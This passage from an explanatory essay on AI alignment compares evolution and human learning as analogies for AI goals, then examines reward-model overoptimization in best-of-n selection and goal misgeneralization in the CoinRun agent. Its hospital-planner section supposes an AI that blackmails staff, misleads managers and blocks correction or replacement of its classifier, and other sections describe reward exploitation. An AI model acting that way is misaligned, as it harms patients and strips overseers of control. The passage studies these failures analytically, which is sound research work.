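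Byrnes replies that Pope has explained only how people pass ideas on, not how they discard the bad ones and build on the rest. One reader asked whether models that reason at length about hard problems already come close to Pope's conditions. These models do learn something as they reason, but the resemblance is only partial, because gradient descent has already directly shaped whatever goals they have, while genes influence a person's learned goals only indirectly.

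Pope's argument about culture concerns how suddenly capabilities rise. His separate argument about goals is that every brain starts learning afresh in the environment it is born into, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two networks from separate training runs than like one network in two settings. This is a serious problem for the analogy, since the claim about AI concerns a system that has already learned its goal and then meets a new situation.

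The same argument also weakens the half of the analogy about capabilities. Stone Age hunting skills did not carry over to rocket engineering, which modern engineers had to learn. An innate ability to learn did carry over, along with innate drives that now lead people to have fewer children than they could. The human case is therefore better evidence about AI systems that keep learning after training than about ones that don't.

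### Could evolution have made people want fitness?

In an earlier post, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope argues that natural selection had almost no chance of making people care about fitness for its own sake. Selection can act only on traits that vary, and no ancestral human could value inclusive genetic fitness more than others did, because none had the concept. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that early humans couldn't learn from their senses that DNA existed, so a brain that aimed at fitness would have needed an innate model of it. Food and pain were much easier to specify. A language model, however, is trained on text about human values throughout its training, so its developers don't face the same obstacle.

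But ancestral humans presumably knew what grandchildren were, and natural selection could have made them want grandchildren above everything else. It didn't, perhaps because working out how each friendship or meal would affect the number of one's grandchildren took too much thought, and simpler desires worked better. Whatever the reason, a mind can have a concept close to the base objective without that being what it wants most. Pope's argument explains why people don't pursue fitness under that name, but not why they pursue so many other things.

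Kaj Sotala goes further and denies that fitness was the target at all. His *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) illustrates this with someone who breeds moths for a light color. Suppose a single gene sets the color and has a light and a dark version. The breeder starts with 100 moths: 36 with two light copies, 48 with one of each and 16 with two dark copies. All of the first group look light enough to breed, as do three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 copies of the gene, the next generation gets

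$$36\cdot100 + 36\cdot50 = 5400 \text{ light copies}, \qquad 36\cdot50 + 8\cdot100 = 2600 \text{ dark copies}.$$

The light version started with 120 copies, so its fitness is 5400/120 = 45. The dark version started with 80, so its fitness is 2600/80 = 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favored light moths, but the breeder was selecting for lightness, not for a high number. The calculation is the same if birds do the choosing. Biologists have reached a similar view without AI in mind. *Concepts of fitness and selection* examines four definitions of fitness and argues that under each one, fitness measures the intensity of selection.

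The traits that selection favors also change. When soot from factories blackened English cities, dark moths were harder for birds to see and became more common; when the air got cleaner, light moths became common again. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbors and take their water, but once every plant has a trunk, they all put energy into wood that they could have put into fruit. Sotala concludes that nobody should expect minds to aim at fitness, though they might well aim at particular things selection favored, such as looking after their children.

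Sotala argues that the link between sex and family size was never simple, so contraception didn't break it. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraception, often by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Children survived only if adults wanted to keep them alive, and most people still want children. In a 2022 survey, only 22% had no children and wanted none. People have always weighed children against other desires, and now they do so in different circumstances. Sotala thinks that if AI training resembles selection for parental care more than selection for fitness, the human case is weak evidence that alignment will last.

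The commenter leogao accepted most of these facts but rejected the conclusion. A breeder could choose a color at random, but the moths in sooty cities became dark because dark moths survived. Survival and reproduction explain why selection favored one color and then the other, so they are closer to the real criterion than either color is. The argument for misalignment also doesn't depend on new drives, because the old drives can stay unchanged and have very different results in a new environment.

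Another commenter pointed out that selecting for fitness always means selecting for whatever has the same effect in the current environment, since no further step selects for fitness "itself." Sotala's comparison with parental care therefore assumes that developers have already ruled out every other disposition that looks like care during training.

In response, Sotala accepted the weak claim that a goal may stop serving its original purpose when circumstances change enough, but rejected the strong claim that the human record gives good reason to expect an AI's behavior to become almost unrecognizable. leogao thought the argument needed only the weak claim. leogao argued that abstract drives such as curiosity, altruism and fear of death leave people to work out what to do, so these drives can suddenly produce behavior nobody has seen before, like the campaign that wiped out smallpox. Sotala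 answered that ancient people would have understood why someone might want to destroy a disease. That is probably true, but recognizable motives can still lead to harmful actions. How far an AI's behavior might change is a separate question, which evidence from one species can't settle.

### Byrnes's alternative: drives and a lifetime of learning

Byrnes also rejects the comparison with evolution, but because he thinks it matches the wrong parts. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he notes that natural selection produced the brain's learning algorithm from scratch, whereas engineers write their learning algorithms themselves and at most let an automated search adjust a few settings. He therefore compares the human genome to the code programmers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to an AI's training.

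| Part of AI development | Evolution analogy | Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | no counterpart | evolution, as designer of the genome |
| Training | natural selection over many generations | learning within one lifetime |
| What training rewards | inclusive genetic fitness | whatever satisfies innate drives |
| Trained system | the human brain | an adult |
| Learned goals | hunger, sexual desire, love of children | an adult's plans, attachments and principles |

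Hunger is a learned goal in the first analogy and part of the reward function in the second. This changes the question from why hungry people don't maximize fitness to how a person with a given set of drives comes to want particular things. Pope also prefers the second analogy, partly because billions of people provide evidence for it, while the human species evolved only once. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, he initially gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking about AI goals and evolution about 4%, though he later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

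The evidence from individual people is mixed. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not wipe them out if given enormous power, so Pope thinks values learned in one setting can survive a large gain in capability. But people don't reliably pursue reward. Most would refuse to press a button that flooded their brain with pleasure but killed a member of their family, because the values they had already learned would override the reward signal that helped create those values. This result would please a developer who wanted an AI to keep loving dogs, but not one who wanted it to maximize the reward signal.

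Byrnes's account of the brain explains how this can happen. *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (last revised in 2026) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of its volume, and a Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part, which includes the cortex, produces useless signals at first but gradually builds a model of the world. The steering part has built-in instincts and sends out rewards, such as for eating when hungry. According to Byrnes, a squirrel and a human learn such different things largely because their steering parts reward different things. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, calls Byrnes's account a remarkable synthesis, but it's still a theory, and its details could be wrong.

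The steering part has no direct access to the concepts that the learning part acquires. A mouse, for instance, has an innate circuit that makes it run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The genome can't attach that reaction to the mouse's learned idea of a bird, because the neurons that will store the idea can't be specified in advance. Similarly, no innate drive refers to debt, so a person who wants to get out of debt must have formed that goal from older drives and a learned understanding of money.

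The human brain has something like an objective–search split, but not quite where the planning-agent formula would put it. The innate drives are fairly separate from the skills. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. Similarly, Ozempic reduces hunger without impairing arithmetic. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes says that programmers of a brain-like AI would have a "reward function slot" in their code. But that slot holds what trains the system, not the goals it ends up with. An adult's goals depend on concepts the adult also uses for everything else, so nobody could replace a wish to pay off a mortgage without disturbing some knowledge of mortgages. Byrnes also suspects that a learner without innate curiosity would never become very capable, so the drives may shape capabilities as well as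 goals.

This picture partly supports both sides of the argument about goal slots. Belrose and Pope can point to adults, whose goals and knowledge are thoroughly mixed. Soares can reply that adults still pursue their goals capably in circumstances their ancestors never met, and that inventing condoms, for example, didn't require a replaceable goal.

Byrnes's analogy still gives reason to worry about unexpected goals. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa and comes back in 2025. She gave them a taste for sugar so that they would eat well and a drive to explore their surroundings, and she finds them drinking Coca-Cola and exploring video games indoors. The drives still work as designed, but people have used their growing abilities to create options that Ev never considered. Ev left them alone until she returned, whereas developers can watch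 an AI work and intervene. Byrnes considers that a major difference, though he doubts people will be able to follow everything a highly independent AI discovers.

### Success or failure by whose standard

Some writers think humans have done well by natural selection's standard. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), measures success by the number of copies of human genes. He estimates that humans score more than 10,000 if a typical great ape species scores 1. An AI that did as well by human values would make the future better than almost anyone hopes. Cannell adds that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of other intelligent species that died out. Katja Grace argues in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) that humanity is plausibly doing "astonishingly well" by natural selection's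 goals, partly because it might spread through the universe.

Cannell's critics reply that natural selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations as such. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than other members of the species will spread, even if each copy slightly reduces everyone's offspring and the species eventually goes extinct as a result. By the standard of relative frequency, people who knowingly choose to raise fewer children than they could are failing, however many humans there are. Cannell considers this a quibble, because the disaster people fear from AI corresponds to extinction, and humans aren't extinct.

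Cannell's measure is a fair reply to the claim that misaligned goals must lead to total failure, but a poor reply to Soares's narrower point that selection for fitness didn't produce minds that care about fitness. A large population can result from goals that merely happen to help human genes spread, and that effect may not last. Most countries now have birth rates below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep their populations steady.

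By their own standards, people have little reason to regret any of this. Someone who has two children and enjoys painting hasn't failed at anything they care about, and few people would trade friendship or music for a larger share of the gene pool. By those standards, human values generalized rather well, because people kept their old attachments in a new world and found new ways to act on them. But developers who train an AI are in the position of natural selection, not of the people it produced. An AI could be just as content with its own values, and just as good at acting on them, while caring very little about what its developers wanted. A reader of *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values* had a similar worry, that evolution under much the same pressures might produce many different sets of values, each about equally good for fitness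 but terrible by the standards of the others.

Natural selection has no intentions, so writers can judge human goals by gene counts, relative frequency or parental care and reach different conclusions. Byrnes makes the same point about Ev, who might be delighted or horrified if people replaced their DNA with an artificial molecule, depending on which goal the storyteller had given her. Developers do have intentions, even if vague ones, and an AI's goals have generalized well only if they still match those intentions in new situations.

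## A language model steered by a separate reward model

AI developers can put some of their intentions into a separate component of a system. For language models, this is often a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. The language model proposes answers and the reward model scores them. Engineers deliberately separated the objective from the search for answers, so they can replace the reward model without changing what the language model knows.

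### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest way to combine the two parts is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this needs no extra training and works with almost any model, but a larger n makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model plays the role of R in the planning-agent formula, but it scores the text of an answer rather than the predicted outcome of acting on it.

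Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers, each with a judgment of which is better. Most of these answers are ordinary, but the answer that the reward model scores highest out of n becomes less ordinary as n grows. Let u be the fraction of the language model's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of n answers, u has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1 when n is large. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with n = 64, the highest-scoring answer comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. A reward model could be accurate on the other 99% of answers and still choose badly about half the time.

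Researchers measure the size of this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the answers the system now gives, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. Selection makes an answer at position u likelier by a factor of nuⁿ⁻¹, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 0 for n = 1, about 1.84 for n = 16 and about 5.91 for n = 1,000. The factor nuⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n, so best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. An answer that the language model writes once in a million tries will be the best of 1,000 at most once in a thousand times.

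### The gold score rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how the quality of the winning answers changes as n grows. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which they called the gold score. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then had a smaller reward model select answers and measured the winners' gold scores.

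The small model's score kept rising as n grew, but the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. For best-of-n, they found that the average gold score, measured from its starting level, follows a short formula:

$$\text{gold score} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here a is the initial rate of improvement, and b determines how quickly that rate falls with further selection. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

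The values of a and b depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues plot them as smooth curves against its size rather than giving one pair of numbers, so this example uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25:

| n | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, the gold score would fall back to its starting level at d = 4, when n is about 24 million. If b were half as large, the score would only peak at that point. Larger reward models had smaller values of b in the experiment, and because KL grows slowly with n, even a moderately better reward model allows far more selection before the gold score starts to fall.

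One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the system returned "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the small reward model and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100, it returned a muddled description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the small model and −0.34 on the gold model. The language model had produced the right answer, but the selection discarded it. With n = 30,000, the system returned an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model can evidently make mistakes too. The experiment measures how far one network's scores depart from another's, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any difference between the labels and what people really want.

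Ordinary noise in the small model's scores can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the gold score plus an independent, normally distributed error, where the gold scores have variance 3 and the errors have variance 1. Then each extra point of score raises the gold score by three-quarters of a point on average, so selecting for higher scores would never make the average gold score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

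In this experiment, selection caused the distribution shift. The prompts were ordinary and the language model didn't change, but selecting for extreme scores favored answers that the reward model couldn't judge well. The experiment is therefore a much harder test of the objective than of the skill. It supports the view that learned objectives fail under strong selection, but it provides little evidence about whether skills still work in unfamiliar situations.

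When Gao and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead of selecting among its answers, the gold score again rose and then fell, following the slightly different formula d(a − b ln d). Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Having two components makes overoptimization easier to observe but doesn't cause it.

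### What later experiments found

Whether more selection eventually does harm depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors, because a very high score can come from either a very good answer or a very large error. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, large ones are so rare that a higher score always means a better answer on average. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge ones are more common, an extreme score eventually becomes almost useless as a sign of quality, and the selected answer is no better than a random one. Selection can even do worse than random choice if the reward model makes its largest errors on the worst answers.

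They then examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing programs. One of the six involved Nemotron-340B, a very large model. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 7.6 percentage points compared with choosing at random. Size alone therefore doesn't protect a reward model from overoptimization, but overoptimization at everyday values of n is less common than the 2022 result might suggest. Gui and colleagues stress that these experiments can't show what would happen with thousands of answers.

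An unfamiliar input can make performance peak at a much smaller n. On a set of mathematics problems, a reward model called Tulu did best at about n = 64 when it saw both the question and the answer. When it saw only the answer, it did best at n = 4, and by n = 256 the share of correct answers had fallen by 6 percentage points. The drop nearly vanished when a placeholder replaced the question, so the missing question wasn't the whole reason for it. The changed input layout probably mattered too.

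More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They selected from as many as 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold score each reward model could reach. This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified model, that the average gain can't exceed

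$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in the quality of answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities inside the braces sets the limit. If developers search harder without collecting more comparisons, the extra search eventually gains nothing and may do harm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of ln M by only about 40%.

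This formula treats search and information about the goal almost alike, since K also grows with the logarithm of n. In practice, generating more answers takes only more computing time, while each new comparison needs a person or system that can judge correctly. This gives developers a practical reason to increase search faster than information about the goal.

A reward model's accuracy on an ordinary test is a poor guide to how well it works for training another model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, a separate gold judge rated the models trained with them as worse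 writers.

In one of these comparisons, the writer trained by a reasoning judge reached an Elo rating of 803 and then dropped to 501, while the writer trained by the quick judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so the written reasoning may not be the cause of the worse result. Either way, no one could tell from the test stories how a judge would behave once another model was being trained to score well with it.

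### The hospital planner

Overoptimized systems go wrong because of their objective, but the tornado answer looks like nonsense rather than the competent pursuit of an alien goal. Belrose and Pope build an argument on this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They imagine hospital software that asks a language model for N possible plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. One might fear that with a large enough N, the software would avoid lawsuits by any means, such as blackmailing the administrators into canceling all surgery.

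Belrose and Pope expect the best-scoring plan to be much sillier and full of reassuring features, because the classifier has learned which features of past plans went along with lawsuits. The plan might tell the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. A plan that mentions blackmail wouldn't score best, because replacing the blackmail with more cleaning and checking would improve its score. They conclude that even unlimited search for a simple inner objective may not produce coherent pursuit of that objective.

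The results on best-of-n are consistent with this. The tornado answer got a high score from the reward model and served no further purpose. Selection also adds little skill, because it can make an answer at most n times as likely. A clever blackmail plan would have to come from the language model. When Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one didn't exploit the reward model more than the smaller one, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A system that fails like this can still hurt people, such as patients who don't get the surgery they need, but it won't resist anyone who tries to turn it off.

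However, the hospital software only samples plans at random, and a capable planner would search in a more directed way. Belrose and Pope grant in a footnote that a real inner optimizer would be more sophisticated, but argue that it would still just select whatever a classifier scores highly. That is true, but it leaves open how much skill a high score requires, which depends on what the classifier looks at.

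If the classifier looks only at the text of a plan, the argument holds even for a very capable planner. Such a planner might work out the classifier's weaknesses and write the best-scoring text on its first attempt. Gao and colleagues left such deliberate manipulation out of their study because their models were too weak for it, and warned that their formulas might stop working for models capable of it. But the planner's output would still be a strange piece of text. Once that text is written, the score can't go any higher, so the planner has no reason to do anything to the hospital.

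Suppose instead that the classifier reads the hospital's records at the end of the year, and the planner spends the year trying to make those records score well. The highest-scoring records might be just as absurd as the endless cleaning, perhaps 10,000 inspections and no patients, but getting an actual hospital to produce them would take skill. The planner would have to turn patients away, mislead the managers, and keep anyone from correcting the records or replacing the classifier. Blackmail, which gained nothing when it was only a sentence in a plan, might work as an action. Belrose and Pope's argument fails here because a planner can pursue an absurd goal competently.

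Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyze this second kind of system mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study agents whose reward depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot whose reward is a random function of its camera images would do everything it could to produce high-scoring images, which might include rearranging the world. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective does worse than one that knows nothing. To prevent this, the designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what they want.

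Their example of a realistic system is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and good results on simulated tests. Acting at random, the agent would probably do little damage, since even getting a code change accepted takes competence. It would need skill to be dangerous, as in Soares's argument.

But the proof makes strong assumptions. The agent must know how its environment works, find the best policy for its objective, and never have that objective revised. Pursuing an arbitrary objective to the limit must also lead to a world of almost no value to people. In practice, developers can revise a reward model when they see it fail, and no real agent searches perfectly. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount yields valuable outcomes, much as stopping at the peak of the gold score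 does. Their result is a reason to expect competent failures from very capable agents that learn from outcomes, but developers can't use it to determine how close any current system is to that level of capability.

### Millidge's case that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. The idea came from a conjecture in a paper on training language models with feedback that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model that writes the answers. Millidge gave several reasons, most of which concern a system with these two parts.

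A reward model is often just a single extra layer on top of a language model, and developers put far less effort into training it than into the language model itself. This is weak evidence that judging is easy, because the extra layer relies on everything the language model underneath it has learned. Larger judges also give better results. Gao and colleagues got better gold scores from larger reward models, and Raychev and colleagues found that a writer with 4 billion parameters kept improving as its quick-verdict judge grew beyond that size. Raychev and colleagues caution that their finding doesn't prove judging is harder than writing. Still, both results count against the idea that a small judge is good enough for hard optimization.

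Millidge adds that language models already judge ethical questions about as well as people do, because people write about their values all the time. But as Soares objects, good answers to moral questions show only that a system has learned the answers. In the riddle example, the language model could come up with the sponge, but the reward model determined what the system returned. Alignment depends on whether the part that makes the choices uses what the system has learned.

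A more theoretical reason is that judging is easier than doing, just as checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But this comparison assumes a checker that never accepts a false proof. A learned judge makes mistakes, and a search through many candidates can find them.

Suppose a reward model gives a top score to a bad answer once in 1,000 cases, and that an answer with a top score is always chosen. The chance of such an error is 0.1% with one answer, 1.6% with 16 answers and 63% with 1,000. The reward model is equally accurate on each answer, but a larger search gives it more chances to make an error. The six failures that Gui and colleagues found were all in programming, where running a program against a set of tests would have caught many of the errors. Judging an answer may well be easier than producing one when such tests exist, but a learned reward model isn't necessarily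 as reliable as the tests.

Millidge also argues that a system that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad, and will usually be fine. But a system that is unsure how to achieve something has to explore, and must handle its uncertainty in just the right way.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) partly supports this. Sriraman and Block judge a method by how often its answers win in paired comparisons. They prove that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal by this measure but can still exploit the reward model's errors, and they offer a variant that removes the problem without any loss. Their proofs require a language model and a reward model of at least modest quality.

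A cautious system must detect when its scores are unreliable, but the errors that selection finds are often ones to which the reward model confidently gives a high score. Developers can train several reward models and distrust any answer on which the models disagree, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls this impractical because organizations typically train only one reward model for each field. Its method adds pessimism to a single existing reward model. Gui and colleagues took the simpler approach of capping n. In the six bad combinations, this raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always choosing from 32, but they needed answers of known correctness to set the cap. Another common precaution is to penalize a model during training for moving away from its original behavior. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had much the same effect as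 stopping the training early, and it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that behavior.

Caution also has a drawback that Millidge's argument leaves out. Being cautious does little harm only when doing nothing is an acceptable result. In the hospital, a planner that treats every doubtful operation as bad will recommend cleaning the room and sending the patient home. People also want very capable AI largely for things nobody has done before, and a cautious reward model would give those low scores.

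Millidge's remaining reasons come from human life. People rarely get into trouble by mistaking a bad outcome for a good one; more often they don't know what they want or can't achieve it. Young children know what they want long before they are any good at getting it. But these people are judging by their own values, while a reward model has to judge by somebody else's. A child who knows what they want may have a poor idea of what their parents want.

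Millidge concedes that a language model optimizing directly against a reward model without restraint might find weaknesses in it, especially if the language model is much more powerful, as is typical. That is the situation in which Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Millidge and Soares therefore disagree largely about how hard future systems will search. With light selection, a learned judge is usually good enough, as most of the 65 combinations show, and Millidge's optimism is reasonable, but Soares's argument concerns systems that search much harder.

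## The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin

When a reward model picks among a language model's answers, engineers know which part of the system holds the objective. Most game-playing agents have no separate part for the objective. The reward exists only during training, and the finished network turns each image of the game directly into a move. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to show experimentally that such an agent can keep its skill in a new situation and use it for the wrong goal.

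Their best-known example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents play unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin brings a reward. Software generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many as they like and test it on others.

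Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else. In the test levels, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged the monsters and got to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin and collected it only if they happened to run into it. A badly chosen reward can't explain this behavior, because the reward matched what the researchers wanted the agents to do.

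In training, getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end had always earned the same reward. The levels varied in nearly every other way, so the agents learned to handle almost any arrangement of obstacles, but they never had to look for the coin.

### Mazes, keys and chests

In another game, the agent is a mouse in a maze, and the reward is a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still relied on the location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because by then the corner was an unreliable guide to the cheese.

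In a second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so no location could serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. This counts as a failure only if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training was consistent with either goal. Brown and Young's maze agents tended to go by shape instead of color, so the direction of this bias differs between experiments.

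The last task has keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suspect that agents learn such proxies partly because they encounter them more often than the real reward.

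### Two parts that disagree

All these agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that trains an actor and a critic together. The actor takes in the image on the screen and gives a probability for each possible move. The critic takes in the same image and predicts how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, training judges a move by its advantage:

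$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

V(s) is the critic's prediction before the move, V(s′) is its prediction afterward, and r is any reward the move earned. The discount factor γ, here 0.999, makes later rewards count slightly less. If A is positive, the move turned out better than the critic predicted, and training makes it more likely. For example, if the critic predicts 6 before a jump over a monster and 7 after it, with no reward in between, A is 0.999 × 7 − 6, or about 0.99, so the actor will jump more often in similar situations. PPO also limits how far each round of training can shift the actor's probabilities of choosing each move.

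The critic scores states, so it is the closest thing in this agent to the R of a planning agent. However, the actor doesn't search for moves that lead to high-scoring states. After training, it chooses moves without the critic, so deleting the critic wouldn't change how the agent plays.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by giving it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to expect reward near the end wall.

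They then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. In a typical run, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, where the coin had always been in training, and fell after the agent passed it. An actor seeking the states the critic scored highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin".

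No single stored goal explains both results. If an engineer replaced the critic after training with one that predicted reward perfectly, the agent would still run past the coin. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could end up with the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by a team at DeepMind, describes an imaginary flight-booking assistant whose goal can be replaced. The assistant scores each flight using three weights, for its cost, its number of stops and whether it leaves at night, and books the flight with the highest score. Its user, Alice, prefers cheap daytime flights but hates stops so much that she has twice taken a nonstop night flight. Weights of −1, −5 and −3 explain her choices, but so do 1, −5 and 2, which would make the assistant book expensive night flights. Anyone who noticed the mistake could correct it by resetting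 the three numbers, but nobody knows of a similar set of numbers that determines the CoinRun agent's goal.

An actor and a critic may learn different things because the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts reward. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the agent only needs to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. To predict its total reward, it would also need the number of parts still to come.

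Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on the collection of games that includes CoinRun, using separate image-processing networks for the actor and the critic. Compared with a shared network, the actor's network held 20% less information about which training level the agent was in and 23% more about which move the agent had just made. The critic's network held 35% more information about the level and 48% less about the move.

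The CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared a network except for its final layers, so this result doesn't directly explain their disagreement. But it suggests that the two were pulling the shared layers in different directions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that if the critic's errors dominate the training of a shared network, the network may become good at predicting reward but poor at improving the agent's play.

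The actor may still have a goal of its own, even though the permeable wall rules out a goal that both parts use. It could contain a representation of "further right" that guides its jumps, or just a strong habit of pressing right and many habits for getting past obstacles. Belrose and Pope's view that goals only summarize habits fits this agent well, because for a character that can only run and jump, the two descriptions predict nearly the same behavior.

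### What the failure requires

Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be diverse enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise the agent may memorize sequences of moves that fail elsewhere. There must also be a proxy for the intended goal that fails in the new situation. They consider both conditions easy to meet, because most real tasks require varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. But the conditions aren't sufficient, because whether the agent learns the proxy also depends on the biases of the network and the training method.

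Neither condition involves an objective inside the agent. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. They define the failure by behavior, using a formal test of whether a goal explains an agent's path better than a fixed rule does. CoinRun therefore supports the parts of Soares's argument that don't require the goal to be a separate part of the agent. The agent learned a widely useful skill from varied tasks, and the correct rewards were consistent with more than one goal. CoinRun provides no evidence that a capable system would resist its constraints, because this agent had no constraints.

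It is also only weak evidence that skills generalize further than goals. The researchers moved the coin but left everything else about the levels alone, so the agent needed no new skill to reach the end. Other changes can make a CoinRun agent's capabilities fail, and Langosco and colleagues give changed image contrast as an example in slides on the same work. The experiment shows that a goal can fail while skills hold up, but to compare how far the two generalize, researchers would have to make changes that were equally difficult for both.

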